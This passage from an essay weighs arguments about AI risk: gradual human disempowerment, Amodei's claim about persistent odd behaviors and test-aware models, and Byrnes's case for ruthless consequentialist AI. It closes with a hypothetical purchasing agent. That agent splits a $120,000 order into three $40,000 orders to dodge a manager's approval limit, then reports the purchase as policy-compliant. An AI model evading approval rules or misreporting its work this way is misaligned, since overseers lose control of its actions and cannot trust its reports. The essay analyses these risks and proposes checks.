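If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.15, delegation settles at 1 − *b*/*a*, or half of all decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose the means to resist as they hand over more. We can represent this by replacing *b* with *b*(1 − *x*), which gives d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*) *x*(1 − *x*). With the same numbers, delegation no longer settles at half but continues until AI makes all the decisions. The dispute therefore depends on whether opposition stays strong as dependence grows, which neither paper measures.

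Delegating decisions is not a catastrophe by itself, because people can keep the power to change the arrangement, as they do with doctors, pilots and central banks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of unsupervised AI spending. These would track how much people have delegated, but not the equally important question of whether people who try to take a decision back succeed.

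The early data are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority and apparently followed complete scripts it wrote for personal decisions involving their values. In a set of user feedback, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. People who let a chatbot write a breakup message give up some independence, but this is far short of a government no longer needing its citizens.

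These descriptions can lead policymakers to different rules on AI ownership. Salib would let AI systems own property to reduce the risk of conflict, whereas Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership among the ways to preserve human influence.

### A more moderate claim

Amodei criticizes the pessimists' assumption of a single goal, then makes a weaker claim that he considers more robust. He argues that training produces many strange and unwanted behaviors, for many different reasons. Some of them will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. The damage will be small while models are weak, but could eventually threaten humanity as they become powerful. He writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens", and that the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is enough to make the danger real. He denies,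 however, that disaster is inevitable or even probable.

His examples vary widely. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, conclude from an argument about animal rights that humanity deserves extinction, or decide that it is inside a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It could develop something like paranoia. It could also enjoy power for its own sake, as a fictional mastermind does, without having reasoned that power would help it achieve anything else.

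Amodei answers three objections. Critics say experimenters entrap models in artificial situations that invite bad behavior. He replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognize only afterwards. Others hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as people do. He argues that they could all fail in the same way, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may come from a handful of base models. Others hope that companies will catch problems before release, but he points out that some models recognize when they are being tested.

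The claim assumes very little about the system's design, but it isn't enough to work out how worried to be. Suppose training leaves a model with 100 odd behaviors, each with a 5% chance of being persistent, and a persistent one has a 2% chance of being destructive. If the behaviors are independent, the probability that at least one is both persistent and destructive is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 1,000 odd behaviors it is about 63%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Amodei gives no figures for them.

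He did set a target that bears on controllability when he said in January 2026 that he thought Anthropic could feasibly train Claude that year so that it "almost never" went against the spirit of its constitution. Readers could fairly disagree about whether the four intrusions into real systems that Anthropic later found are rare enough to meet this target or are a failure of control in the sort of situation that matters. The claim would be easier to test if he had named a rate and the situations in which it should hold.

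### What a general claim gives up

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose researchers have a 95% chance of finding something alarming in the next model if a general claim is true, and an 80% chance if it is false, because they search hard and models have many quirks. Finding something alarming then raises a 50% belief in the claim to only about 54%. Now suppose a more specific claim implies a 60% chance that changing a model's beliefs about its grader will greatly change its behavior, compared with 10% if the claim is false. Observing a large change would raise a 50% belief to about 86%, and failing to observe one would lower it to about 31%.

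General claims about AI risk can also be hard to disprove. A long run of clean tests should count against them, but their defenders can reply that the model recognized the tests. Some models do, so the reply may be correct. However, if defenders give it every time, no result can count against their claim. They should therefore say in advance which tests they would accept, such as ones where researchers have checked inside the network for signs that the model recognized the test.

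Arguments for extinction risk can also be vague for good reasons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three obstacles to making a strong one. The most convincing argument would be a detailed, workable path to extinction, which nobody should publish. A persuasive enough warning might lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. And any path that a human can describe in full doesn't need superhuman intelligence. Nielsen takes the risk seriously but thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, and that many people therefore choose their position by temperament or by what their friends believe.

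The obstacles Amodei describes are a better reason to be vague about weapons than about training. A researcher can predict that a model will deceive its grader under certain conditions without helping anyone build a bomb. Regulators also need that kind of detail. Amodei wrote that much stronger government action should wait for better evidence of concrete danger and enough specificity to write rules that might work. His moderate claim can justify looking for the danger, but it is too vague for a legislator to write a rule from.

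### Whether the newer descriptions will last

The persona account and the finding of inconsistent failures fit current language models better than the old stories do, but they depend more on how developers train those models. The persona account assumes that a model's behavior still comes mainly from characters it learned in pretraining, so it may need to be retracted if reinforcement learning comes to dominate. AI Frontiers compares this newer part of training to the method behind AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games with strategies people found alien. The LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that a simple persona theory shouldn't apply to reasoning models at all, though its author concedes that Claude kept a fairly similar persona after such training. The finding of inconsistent failures may need to be retracted for the same reason, since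 the late o3 checkpoint broke promises consistently.

Byrnes makes the most developed argument that today's reassuring behavior will not last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks how an AI could found a company or invent a new science, which random actions would never achieve. He thinks that in practice the AI must either imitate people who know what to do, or want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not.

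Search algorithms, by contrast, may find that drugging a person works when their aim is to make that person happy, and if they are penalized for lying, they learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes believes that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so superintelligence will need the full power of consequentialism. It could come from changing language models or, as he expects, from a new kind of AI closer to the human brain. His earlier post *Foom & Doom 2* forecast the same shift to a new design. He predicts that either kind of AI will be ruthless unless someone first invents a way to prevent it. Humans also rely on consequentialist learning, but evolution gave them social instincts, and he is trying to work out how to build those instincts into a machine.

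Byrnes defends the limit on imitation with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humans did after starting with none. They would have to keep learning, and they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only real success and failure could provide this reliably. Over the centuries, learning from results would outweigh whatever decency the models had absorbed from human text. If each century added as much training as the original text provided, that text would make up only a tenth of the total after nine centuries.

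Readers challenged several steps:

- Reinforcement learning already makes up a growing part of language-model training, so Byrnes should be less certain that their abilities come from imitation.
- A system that starts from human text might become a consequentialist with humanlike goals. Developers could keep training its character as it learns, and it could check new lessons against the values it already has, as people do.
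- A model can leave itself notes. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes's follow-up, a commenter suggests one about where to look first when a particular bug returns.

Byrnes thinks notes are inadequate. He imagines people from before linear algebra existed, each hired for one hour and allowed to pass notes to the next. He thinks they would never invent the subject, because absorbing the ideas already in the notes takes longer than an hour. This is a good argument against relying on notes alone, but it doesn't answer the proposal about character training, which involves changing the model's weights. His reply to that proposal is that the learning process needs some standard of success, and that enough training toward that standard will dilute everything else. His critic sees no reason why character training couldn't remain a fixed share of the total training, and neither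 of them has an experiment to settle the question.

Later evidence counts somewhat against Byrnes's argument but doesn't refute it. He wrote the post in February 2026, and by that autumn AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Either imitation can produce more ability than he thought, or reinforcement learning now supplies more of these models' ability and hasn't yet made them ruthless in the way he predicts. He can answer that a proof is a single task, far short of centuries of independent discovery. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, also from February, he had already withdrawn his old prediction that language models would "plateau", saying instead that they would always fall short of the human brain in some respects. Liron, the podcaster who interviewed him, shares much of his pessimism but said he had changed his mind slightly. Liron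 had expected that even an AI sent to make coffee would try to optimize the universe, but he had found that coding agents do the job and then wait for the next command.

Byrnes is unusually clear about what his description assumes, and he doesn't claim that current models support it. Because he is so clear about those assumptions, almost nothing researchers can observe today counts against the description. The strongest evidence against it would be an AI that keeps learning and discovering for a long time, mainly from its own results, and stays considerate even when it could gain by being inconsiderate.

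### The paperclip story with a purchasing agent

In a paperclip story for language models, a company that makes paperclips might use an agent to buy its steel wire. The agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and a manager must approve anything larger. Its instructions are to keep the factory supplied as cheaply as possible and to follow company policy. One Friday a supplier offers wire for $120,000, but the offer expires at midnight. The manager is away, and by Monday the wire will cost $126,000. The agent places three orders of $40,000 each and reports that it saved $6,000 while following company policy.

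The company likes the savings and raises the agent's limit. Rival factories adopt similar agents, and factories that keep human buyers pay more for wire. A few years later, hardly anyone in the industry knows how to buy wire. When wire with forged safety certificates starts arriving, the managers want to change suppliers, but they can't follow the agent's records, and the suppliers now deal only with other agents.

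| Step | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands the approval rule | Models grasp the purpose of ordinary instructions | Strong; models often admit a shortfall when someone asks |
| It splits the order | Training rewarded savings and never settled what to do when a rule blocks one | Moderate; coding agents exploit similar gaps, but purchasing may differ |
| It reports a success | Training favored reports that look good | Moderate; models oversell difficult work, though the cause is an inference |
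| The company gives it more authority | Managers see savings more easily than broken rules | Plausible from ordinary business experience |
| Human buyers disappear | Competition punishes companies that keep them | A forecast by Kulveit and colleagues; opposition could slow or stop it |
| Nobody can take purchasing back | The skills are gone across the whole industry | Weak; companies can normally hire and train people |

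The story combines a flawed measure, a situation that training left undetermined, and a gradual loss of human influence. It doesn't involve a goal of making paperclips or a misunderstanding of what anyone meant. A different kind of AI could replace the language model with little change except in the first row, since a system that failed to understand the rule might also break it.

This story is also much smaller in scale than Bostrom's. A catastrophe would require the same loss across most of the economy and government, with no way to reverse it, or an agent with far more power and a lasting reason to use it against people. The evidence for those steps is much weaker than the evidence that an agent might split an order. But the company can check the early steps. It can train the agent on savings that the rules forbid, search its records for groups of orders just below the limit, and have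 people run purchasing for a week every year to find out whether they still can.
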